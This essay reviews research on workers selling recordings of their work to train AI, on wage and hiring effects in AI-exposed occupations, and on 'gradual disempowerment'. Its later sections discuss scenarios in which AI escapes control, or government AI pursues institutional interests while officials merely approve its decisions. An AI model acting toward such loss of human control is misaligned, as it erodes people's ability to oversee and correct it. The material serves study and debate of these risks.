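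An unskilled worker hands most of her job to AI, learns little, and has even more reason to hand it over the next year, while a skilled worker stays skilled by doing most of the job herself. Cai calls the unskilled worker's situation a skill trap because, beyond a certain point, she can't rebuild her skill within a normal career.

The archive gets worse because workers who hand everything over to AI leave records that mostly copy what the AI already knew. If everyone starts unskilled, as recent graduates do, workers end up handing over 88 percent of their work. Average skill falls by a third and the quality of the archive by nearly half. Making AI twenty times better at processing the records hardly changes this, because the records never contained the missing information. There is some sign of the problem outside the model. Cai cites a study that found a 25 percent drop in weekly contributions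 to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, after ChatGPT came out.

The remaining experts' records become more valuable. With Cai's numbers, a fully skilled worker who does the job herself adds more than 3,000 times as much new information to the archive as a worker in the trap who hands everything over. This gives the experts no leverage in the model, because nobody pays for data and each worker is too small for her refusal to matter. Real experts face the same problem as the three similar workers in one firm. An expert bargaining alone gains only when so few are left that the buyer can't do without her, but a profession that bargained jointly could gain much earlier.

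Even then, most of the decline in Cai's model takes 50 to 100 years, so today's experts would retire before they earned much from being scarce. An employer that saw the problem coming could also make its junior staff do more work by hand, which would help the juniors but keep the experts from becoming scarce.

### Systems that learn without the seller

Cai's argument depends on AI needing records of human work. If a system can learn from practice, data that other AI systems generate, or somebody else's records, a worker who refuses to sell hers does little to protect herself. This possibility is the most serious problem with treating the sale as the moment workers lose their leverage.

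In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason by attempting maths and coding problems whose answers a computer could check. It saw no human solutions in that stage of training, and its score on a difficult US high-school maths competition rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. Later that year other researchers had a model invent its own coding problems as well as solve them. Both projects still depended on people's work, because they started from models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, but they didn't need the work of any particular person.

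Suppose a worker produces $100,000 a year, and a system trained on practice and other people's records can already produce $55,000 a year in her job. Her own recording would raise that to $60,000. With a bargaining share of one half, she earns $22,500 a year if she refuses to sell the recording and $20,000 if she sells. Refusing saves her $2,500 a year, or about $19,000 over ten years in present value, so she should accept any offer above that. Her wage has already fallen by $27,500 because of data she had no control over. A union cannot do better if the firm already has an equally good system built from outside data.

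Cai accepts that AI can improve on its own in games, formal mathematics and protein structure prediction, where it can check its results quickly and often. But Cai argues that most professional work is different, because the results of a diagnosis or a business strategy come late and people disagree about them. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on data workers, describes how AI companies have dealt with this. A computer can check whether code runs, but there is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so the companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed standards for good work.

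This weakens Cai's argument, because a buyer can train a model against a doctor's written standards as often as against the payroll specialist's grading rules.

### What AI companies still pay experts for

AI companies are paying more for experts' work, which suggests that models cannot yet learn most jobs without them. Mercor, the recruiting platform, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier, and 91 percent of it came from companies that develop AI models, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reporting on Mercor's financial documents. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026). The six largest Chinese labs also spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes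 estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He was announcing his company's new funding, so he has a strong interest in this view, but the revenue supports it so far. Farboodi and colleagues suggest a less hopeful explanation, that AI companies may be hiring experts only to get past a "cold start", the period before AI can do a task at all. Once it can, they think, the data will come from ordinary production.

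The spending also looks smaller from the workers' side. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million for the half-year. It says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If that many worked every week of that period, they earned an average of about $525 a week each.

Buyers also don't come back to the same person. 凤凰网 describes a writer it calls Katya, who had lost her work to ChatGPT and then took a job through Mercor writing model answers and the standards for judging them. She never learned whose AI she was training. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Mercor then offered her a different project, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract. The company still needed writers, but she couldn't rely on the work to pay her rent.

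Buyers have also become choosier. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that labs now work out what each data set adds to a model and blacklist suppliers of messy data. Recorded work can still be expensive. A record of how somebody used an app costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete recording of a workplace task can cost around 10,000 yuan ($1,500). At $1,500 each, the worker who needed $232,000 to break even would have to sell about 155 recordings and keep all the money. Often someone else would sell them. The article describes the founder of a profitable app whose friend at DeepSeek advised him to stop making products and sell his users' data.

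Mercor is preparing for a time when models need fewer human judgements. In July it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that designs practice environments, which some researchers think could replace human feedback for certain kinds of work. Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to start-ups and large companies in other industries. It also expects its gross margin to rise from 33 percent to 56 percent by then. Contractors could then get at most 44 cents of each dollar customers spend, down from about 67, so Mercor's revenue would have to grow by about half to keep their total pay the same.

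Workers who can't stop a system from learning their job can still bargain over how employers use it. The WGA's rule on first drafts, for example, protects a writer's fee even if the chatbot never learned from a member's script.

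## What wages and hiring show so far

A worker can lose leverage and pay without losing her job, so a researcher who only counts jobs could miss the change.

### Signs of lost leverage

Employers seldom cut the pay of people who already work for them, so weaker bargaining power should first lead to smaller raises and lower offers to new hires. Experts should also lose some of their pay advantage over novices, because employers can instead use novices who do passable work with an AI system's help. With fewer good offers elsewhere, workers should change jobs less often and feel less secure in the ones they have.

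Employers would also keep more of what workers produce, which would lower the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. But the labour share was shrinking long before companies trained chatbots on call recordings. Lichtenberg cites an analysis by Joel Suss of the *Financial Times*, who argues that labour has been losing ground to capital since about 1970.

### Pay in exposed occupations

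Most researchers score each occupation's exposure to AI by how many of its tasks a language model could speed up or already handles. They then check whether pay in high-scoring occupations has fallen behind since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The most widely reported figure comes from an investment firm, Apollo Global Management. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025 and scored their exposure to AI using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. They report that real wages have grown 6.7 percentage points less in highly exposed occupations since 2023, with no significant effect on employment. The lowest-paid quarter of occupations lost 10.7 percent, and the highest-paid quarter showed no significant loss. They conclude that companies are taking the gains from AI through lower pay instead of layoffs,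 which the bargaining model would predict.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Only 11 occupations count as highly exposed. With a slightly lower cut-off, the wage gap shrinks to 1.9 percent, and with a higher one it is 1.7 percent and no longer statistically significant. Edlich and Slok also estimate an effect for blue-collar work, although none of the 11 occupations is blue-collar, so at least some of their calculations seem to use the exposure score itself, which runs from 0 to 1, rather than a high-or-low label. If the main calculation does too, 6.7 percent is the gap between scores of 0 and 1, but no occupation scores above 0.75.

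Nearly half the workers in the 11 occupations are customer service representatives. Their real wages rose by 2.6 percent while their employment fell by 5.3 percent, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The paper's employment estimate is a fall of about 6 percent, with a margin of error of 17 points either way, so a large loss of jobs is possible.

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, come closer to measuring bargaining power. They study US industries that depend on office and professional work, such as finance and information, and compare occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the 10th. In government survey data, median hourly pay in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 4.9 percent relative to the others by 2025, with no detectable change in employment. They also compare occupations within the same firm using Revelio, a database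 built from online professional profiles and job advertisements. In that comparison, starting pay had dropped by 10.8 percent by mid-2026. The drop was largest for junior positions, including those held by people over 40.

Workers in the exposed occupations also changed jobs less often. The share who left for another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, and they were no more likely to end up out of work. Pay also had less influence on whether they left. In the most exposed fifth of the sample, a 1 percent higher wage lowered the chance of leaving by about 5 percent before ChatGPT and about 3 percent after. An employer can therefore offer these workers less without losing as many of them as before.

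In the wage formula, this is evidence that the worker's fallback has worsened, because she has fewer good jobs to go to. A recording that only her employer holds would improve the employer's fallback, while a recording on sale to every employer would improve the employer's fallback and worsen hers. Azar and colleagues can't tell why the other jobs became less attractive. Firms may want less of the work that AI does well, or they may have become pickier. The size of the wage loss is also uncertain. The average gap in the government data since 2023 is about 4.6 percent, but it shrinks to roughly 1.3 percent without the weights Azar and colleagues use to make exposed and less exposed occupations comparable.

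### Fewer jobs for the young

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people in the exposed occupations but didn't dismiss more.

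Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen present these as descriptive facts, not as proof that AI caused the fall. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, and some of the later decline reversed that boom. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation also cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 to 9 percentage points.

The young people whom companies didn't hire had little work data to sell, so recordings of their own work can't explain the drop in hiring. They may be competing with AI trained on recordings of other people's work, or with general models that learned from public text. Experienced workers did better in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, which fits the idea that unrecorded skill still protects workers, though this is only a correlation.

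The payroll records also conflict with Azar and colleagues on pay. Base pay has followed a similar path in exposed and less exposed occupations, and young people's starting pay shows no obvious link to exposure. The data may explain part of the disagreement, because ADP's base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and company shares, and Revelio estimates many starting wages instead of observing them. But advertised wages, which Revelio observes, also fell by 8.7 percent. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay in the ADP data grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations. A small loss of pay is plausible, but a loss of 10 percent would need better evidence.

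*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of AI use among 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to government records of earnings and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, journalism and software development. The March 2026 version of the paper rules out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2 percent up to December 2024. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also found very little effect. Workers who had taken on new AI-related tasks earned no more than others, so these tasks hadn't yet brought the better pay that Acemoglu and colleagues hope for.

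Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring juniors.

The Danish comparison could easily miss a loss of leverage, though, because it would show no difference if users and non-users had lost the same amount. Even an accountant who never opens a chatbot may lose leverage if her firm could buy an AI accounting system next month. The data also end before AI agents could do much office work on their own.

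### What clients want from freelancers

Freelancers negotiate a new price for every job, so a change in their leverage should show up sooner. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 workers on Upwork, a large online freelance marketplace, through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. For each quarter, they built a model to predict a worker's number of contracts from four parts of her profile: her self-description, credentials, reputation on the site and hourly rate. They ran the model with every combination of the four to measure how much each added to the prediction, then compared the results from before and after ChatGPT's release.

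Contracts in the most exposed categories, such as translation, fell by 7.0 percent relative to an unexposed category. The three skill signals contributed 7.8 percent less to predicted demand, and price contributed 1.1 percent more. In the last year of data, the skill signals contributed 10.1 percent less and price contributed 1.8 percent more.

Some of this is arithmetic, because the four contributions add up to predicted demand, so when demand falls, their total has to fall by about as much. A profile that begins "legal translator" also identifies the person's kind of work, so in the model a shortage of translation jobs can look like a loss of interest in translators' skills. The small rise in price's contribution is more informative because it goes against the overall decline. Two other tests also support Siddiq and Zhang's view that AI makes freelancers more interchangeable to clients.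 In exposed categories, workers with strong profiles lost more of their advantage, and clients shifted further towards cheaper workers.

*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studies hiring on another site, Freelancer.com, and finds a different pattern. After AI writing tools spread, a tailored application counted for about 70 percent less in clients' choices, while a freelancer's reputation score counted for about 50 percent more. Clients were no more sensitive to price than before. Anyone can now produce a polished application, so clients can learn little from it about who is good at the job. A freelancer's skill may still be worth as much, but she has lost one way to prove it.

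*From Producing to Validating* (2026), based on interviews with freelancers, describes clients who have AI do the job first and then hire a person to check and correct the output for less than the original work used to pay. The WGA's first-draft rule prevents studios from doing this to screenwriters, but most freelancers have no union contract to stop it.

### Whole projects

Clients who can get an entire project from an AI agent have much less reason to hire anyone. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, such as product designs, architectural work and data analyses. They gave AI agents the original instructions and files for each project, and human evaluators compared the results with the professional's work.

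The index measures the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent, about six projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent.

The 41 percent score is a share of projects, not of the money paid for them. Half of the projects cost $200 or less and the average was $633, so an agent that passed mostly small projects would have done much less than 41 percent of the work by value. Mazeika and colleagues also left out jobs that need physical labour or interaction with other people, so the score doesn't cover all freelance work. But a project counts as a failure even if the agent got most of it right, and a client could pay someone a reduced fee to finish it. The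 score may therefore understate how much bargaining power freelancers have lost on the projects that agents fail.

The pay and hiring data in these studies end by June 2026, so they can't show how clients respond to an agent that scores 41 percent. Contracts on Upwork were already falling when agents could complete almost no whole projects, probably because clients were using AI for smaller jobs or parts of larger ones.

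The index also depended on one-time sales of work data. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $200 for each existing work sample, $41 on average. They used the samples to test AI, but a developer could use the same materials to build a practice environment and train a model to do the job.

### Why these studies can't measure the effect of a sale

Exposure scores are assigned to occupations, so they don't show which workers have been recorded to train AI systems. Two payroll specialists have the same exposure score even if one's employer has logged every click for five years and the other's has logged nothing. A translator is highly exposed because general models have learned from enormous amounts of translated text, whether or not she ever sold a recording of her work.

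None of the wage and hiring studies records who supplied training data, what they were paid or which employers can use the resulting AI. The call-centre study had no pay records, and Cullen and Perez-Truglia's consulting-firm trial asks every group for its knowledge, so it has no comparison group that wasn't asked.

Comparing workers who sold their data with colleagues who did not sell wouldn't solve the problem. If one worker's sale lowers everyone's pay, both groups lose the same amount and the comparison shows no difference. The sellers may also have sold because their pay was already falling, like the writer who turned to Mercor after losing her work to ChatGPT.

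A better study would compare whole workplaces. Suppose a company with 140 call centres, each of which sets its own pay, assigned them at random to four equal groups:

| Group | AI system | What the comparison with the group above would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | |
| 2 | A system trained only on outside data | The effect of AI in general |
| 3 | The same system, also trained on recordings from other call centres in the company | The effect of colleagues' data |
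| 4 | The system from group 3, also trained on the centre's own recordings | The added effect of the workers' own data |

The researchers would track raises, starting pay, resignations and counter-offers to people who threaten to leave, over at least two rounds of pay talks. If the standard deviation of average raises across centres is normally 3 percentage points, 35 centres in each group would give the researchers about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference. The company would have to rule out using a better system in any group during the trial, because the threat of one alone could lower pay.

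The trial would miss any loss that spread to other employers. Researchers could look for such losses by extending the Danish method. They could ask thousands of workplaces when they began to train AI on staff recordings and whether they had sold or shared the data, then use government records to follow the recorded workers who changed jobs. A worker's pay should recover when she moves if only her old employer had the recordings, but if they had spread through the industry, her new employer would have the same advantage over her.

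## From bargaining power at work to gradual disempowerment

A worker whose recordings have spread through her industry can't recover her old wage by changing employers. She can still vote, join a protest or press her government to change the law. Some researchers argue that this political power also depends on people's work and would shrink as AI replaced them. They call this gradual disempowerment: people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing control.

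No country has ever been able to do without most of its people's work, so nobody can test this claim directly. The case for it rests on historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives, which are weaker evidence than payroll records.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues make the best-known version of the argument in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025; first released in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*). They think large institutions work in people's interest partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't function without people. A hospital that needs nurses has to offer conditions that nurses will accept, even if no law requires it. A government that needs soldiers can't give orders that most soldiers would refuse.

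If AI does the work of the nurses and soldiers, the hospital and the government no longer face those limits. The deliberate control people have through spending and voting may weaken too, because shoppers need incomes and voters need officials who carry out election results.

This could happen without anyone planning it, since each manager who replaces a worker may only be trying to cut costs. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, argued in a podcast interview recorded in August 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI system faithfully followed its operators' goals.

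### The economy, culture and the state

People influence the economy by working, by spending their wages and by making decisions inside companies. Carmakers build cheap family cars because millions of families can pay for them. If AI replaced most workers, those families would have less to spend, and companies would earn more by serving governments, wealthy owners and one another. Managers would also lose influence, because companies that let them overrule better AI systems would fall behind companies that didn't.

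*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds an earlier stage in which people compete with human-AI teams. If the people in those teams let the assistant's judgement replace their own and still outperform everyone else, more and more work would reflect values that the people doing it might not share.

Until recently, people wrote nearly every story, song and advertisement. AI can now produce all of these in bulk, and it could learn to exploit its audience's weaknesses. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought rejects much of the argument for gradual disempowerment, but he accepts that beliefs which leave people unable to work could spread much further if AI does the work. Such beliefs used to make a society decline, because it needed its members' labour.

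Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI takes over these roles until the state runs efficiently but citizens have few ways to influence it. Politicians still sign the laws but increasingly rely on AI to draft and interpret them. States could also use AI to shape what people believe, making it harder for citizens to organise.

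Losses in one area then cause losses in the others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, and a government that depends on their taxes has a reason to let them replace people faster. People who get their news and companionship from AI may not object. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point, because culture shapes the values people use to govern everything else. It cites the effect of social media algorithms on politics as evidence that this is already happening. That evidence is disputed, since large experiments that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds before the 2020 US election found little effect on their political attitudes.

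### Where the sale of work data comes in

The disempowerment argument is about AI replacing people, however the AI learned to do their jobs. A worker's sale of her recordings matters only as one possible cause of that replacement, and neither the wage models nor the disempowerment paper supplies the step that connects the two.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A firm trains AI on a worker's recordings, loses less if she leaves and pays her less | Cullen and colleagues' wage model |
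| As firms collect more recordings, the whole economy depends less on workers as a group | Inference from the wage model |
| Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Lost influence over the economy, culture and the state feeds on itself until people can't regain it | Kulveit and colleagues |

The wage formula illustrates the inference. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of which depends on people's work. A year-long general strike would cost it $80 billion. If AI companies later supplied $70 billion of the same $100 billion, the strike would cost it $30 billion. With a bargaining share of one half, the most strikers could win in public spending would fall from $40 billion a year to $15 billion. The government could still afford the same schools and hospitals, but the public would have less power to demand them.

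In the wage model, a worker loses pay as soon as the firm could replace her, even if it never does. That result doesn't carry over so easily to a whole country, because workers who are each easy to replace could still be indispensable as a group. A company can replace one payroll clerk overnight because electricians, lorry drivers and chip makers keep working. In a general strike, the data centre that runs the payroll software would also lose its technicians and eventually its power supply.

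Wages could therefore fall many years before workers as a group lost their power over governments. During those years, workers could use that power to win lasting protections, much as Hollywood's writers went on strike while no AI system could finish their scripts. Workers would lose that power only as machines also took over the work of building, powering and repairing other machines.

### Governments that live on oil

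Oil states are the closest real example of governments that barely need their citizens' work. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the hold on power of those states and companies. Economists call countries that live mainly on resource income rentier states. Their rulers gain little from educating people they don't need to tax, and many of these countries grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on governments that live on taxes from AI companies.

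They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

Some oil states have treated their people much better than others, though. Drago and Laine compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, drawing on the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Each country earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler for decades. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109.

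Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference largely to threats the rulers faced. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion, which gave him a strong reason to win people over with public services. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can take back such concessions once the danger has passed, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make rebellion much harder. If they are right that rebellion would be much harder, Oman is a poor guide to how autocrats with advanced AI would behave.

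Norway avoided the problem in a different way. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Masi and Ricciuti, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries which were already fairly democratic escaped the harm. That is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway has always needed its people, whose work and spending still pay for most of its government. Its example shows that a democracy can handle a large income from oil, which is easier than handling an economy in which hardly anyone's work is worth paying for.

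Researchers also dispute whether oil causes bad government at all. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. A commenter on the essays' LessWrong page objected that the essays' comparison of Norway and Congo doesn't prove much because the countries differ in too many other ways. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) wrongly lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

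AI could be worse than oil in two ways. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them. Oil states also need people as soldiers, police and officials, whereas AI might eventually do those jobs too.

### When rulers needed workers

History offers some support for the link between useful labour and political rights. Drago and Laine cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming societies nearly always became steep hierarchies, while industrial states gained from having educated workers and well-off consumers. Weapons followed a similar pattern. Bronze was scarce, so a few chariot warriors could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power spread more widely once armies needed them.

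Other cases point the opposite way. The Black Death of the 1340s killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people and made the survivors' labour far more valuable. In England, Parliament tried to hold down wages by law, but serfdom still faded over the following generations. In much of eastern Europe, landlords responded to the shortage of workers by tying peasants more tightly to the land. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers for nearly everything and used violence to keep them at work.

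So being needed helped workers only where they could refuse, leave or fight back. This fits the bargaining model better than a simple link between economic value and rights, because a worker who can't walk away has no leverage, however much she produces.

### Votes, shares and human jobs

One objection is that people can vote without earning a wage. Retired people have kept generous pensions in many democracies, partly because so many of them vote. Courts and constitutions also protect people who produce nothing a government could tax.

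Retired people, however, live among workers who expect to retire one day and whose taxes pay the pensions. People can also keep legal rights after losing the power that backed them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous, prosperous and formally in charge but no longer have much effect on what happens. In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit gave the example of Britain's tax office, which still collects money in the name of His Majesty, although the King has almost no say in how the government spends it.

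Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later British monarchs gave up power partly because they knew this history. The example counts against the idea that people would gradually lose power without resisting. But it also shows that legal rights do little to protect someone who can't get others to enforce them.

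Davidson's main objection is that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income they produce goes to the people who own them. People could have AI invest their savings, and governments could tax AI income heavily and share out the money. He grants that capital would be very unevenly owned, so economic power would become concentrated among a few people rather than lost to humanity.

Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. Another participant said this would matter more without wages, because somebody who loses her savings can recover if she can still work, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. The same participant noted that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since filed to go public, but under a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control, according to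 Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026).

Some jobs, such as teaching small children or performing live music, may also survive because customers want a person to do them. Drago and Laine answer that parents may still want human teachers, but that the state would have less reason to fund schools. Their answer assumes that parents can't pay the teachers themselves, which is what the argument was supposed to show. If people had income from shares or public payments, they could keep hiring one another.

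Even so, these jobs would give workers much less political leverage than they have now. If every music teacher went on strike, a government that gets its money from data centres would lose little revenue, and the teachers' pupils would suffer most.

### Would anyone resist?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers, with each change making the next more likely and meeting little resistance. Workers have often resisted in the past. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union softening the loss of jobs and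 China's government controlling how companies use AI.

This is a strong objection to any claim that disempowerment will happen smoothly and uniformly everywhere, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and sent thousands of troops against the Luddites, and the machines remained in use. Jedlička accepts that protests against AI are still too small to stop its spread, and points out that people whose jobs depend on AI companies may form a bloc that defends them.

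Protesters also rely on the same leverage that AI might remove. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that, besides striking, voting or rebelling, people can pressure a government by not being around to do the work. Emigration, for example, matters less to a government that needs fewer workers. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, when people may not yet see much reason for it. Davidson is more hopeful about timing because he thinks a slow loss of influence would give people years to understand the problem and respond, with AI to help them.

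### Who would end up with the power

Critics and supporters of the argument disagree most about whether anyone would stay in charge. Davidson thinks the heads of leading governments and AI companies would notice if they were losing control and are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that, if developers can make AI do what its owners want, all people losing power is a tenth as likely as a few people holding extreme power or AI escaping control.

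Kulveit answered that a president or chief executive often serves the institution more than she directs it. A government's AI might therefore pursue the interests of the state, while officials merely approved its decisions. Davidson asked why the officials would not foresee this and change the AI's goals.

The dispute matters little to a call-centre agent, who would lose influence whether a few executives kept control or nobody did. It matters more for the remedy, because the public can tax or vote out a small group of powerful people while it still has the means to do so. Either outcome may be unlikely. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under a radically concentrated economy as an improbable but very serious risk, and considers it possible that AI will bring abundance and greater freedom instead.

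### How much one sale adds

Even if the broader argument is right, an individual worker's sale may contribute almost nothing to the outcome. In the earlier example, outside data had already cost the worker $27,500 a year, and refusing to sell her own recording saved her only $2,500. Millions of refusals might slow automation in jobs that depend on unrecorded know-how. Farboodi and colleagues say a growing number of computer scientists think larger models alone won't be enough for such jobs. But a developer that can use practice environments or another country's data would still make progress.

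The terms of the sales may matter more than their number. Drago and Laine support markets that let people profit from their data, provided people don't cheaply and irreversibly give up an advantage in a way that centralises power. Perpetual, royalty-free licences like Neon's and Claru's don't meet that condition. Vincent and colleagues describe how the advantage then passes to firms with enough money and computing power to combine everyone's data and profit from the whole. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", a few firms or even one would hold nearly all the financial and market power. They doubt that regulation alone could prevent this, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. The capital singularity is a prediction, and their paper does not measure how much selling data has concentrated power so far.

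### Income without leverage

Governments could replace lost wages without restoring any of this influence. Davidson proposes that the state tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year. The recorded worker would need $600,000 invested at 5 percent to replace the $30,000 a year she lost.

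This would protect her against poverty better than the wage did, because she couldn't lose it by being replaced. But she could not use it to bargain. If she disliked a new law, she would have no work to withhold, and under Davidson's rule she couldn't withdraw her capital either. If she sold her shares in one company to buy another's, the first company would carry on as before.

Shares can restore some influence if they carry votes and people vote together. A fund that held a majority of an AI company's votes on behalf of millions of citizens could replace the company's directors. But if the government chose the fund's managers, citizens could influence the company only through elections, and the fund would add nothing to the power they already had.

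The proposed token tax has a similar weakness. A token is a small chunk of text that a language model processes, so the tax rises with the use of AI. Supporters want it passed while governments still depend on workers' votes and taxes. The tax would pay for public services such as pensions, but it would also make governments depend on AI companies for revenue, as oil states depend on oil. Governments might then hesitate to restrict the AI industry.

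A licence for work data that workers can withdraw gives them bargaining power that a state benefit does not. Suppose a country's call-centre agents jointly license their recordings for a year at a time, and the buyers must retire the trained models if the agents refuse to renew. Customers would notice a refusal within a day. If the agents received the same money as a state benefit, their only way to protect it would be to vote. But the licence would protect them only until the companies could rebuild the models from other data. If that took a month, a company would only have to hold out for a month.
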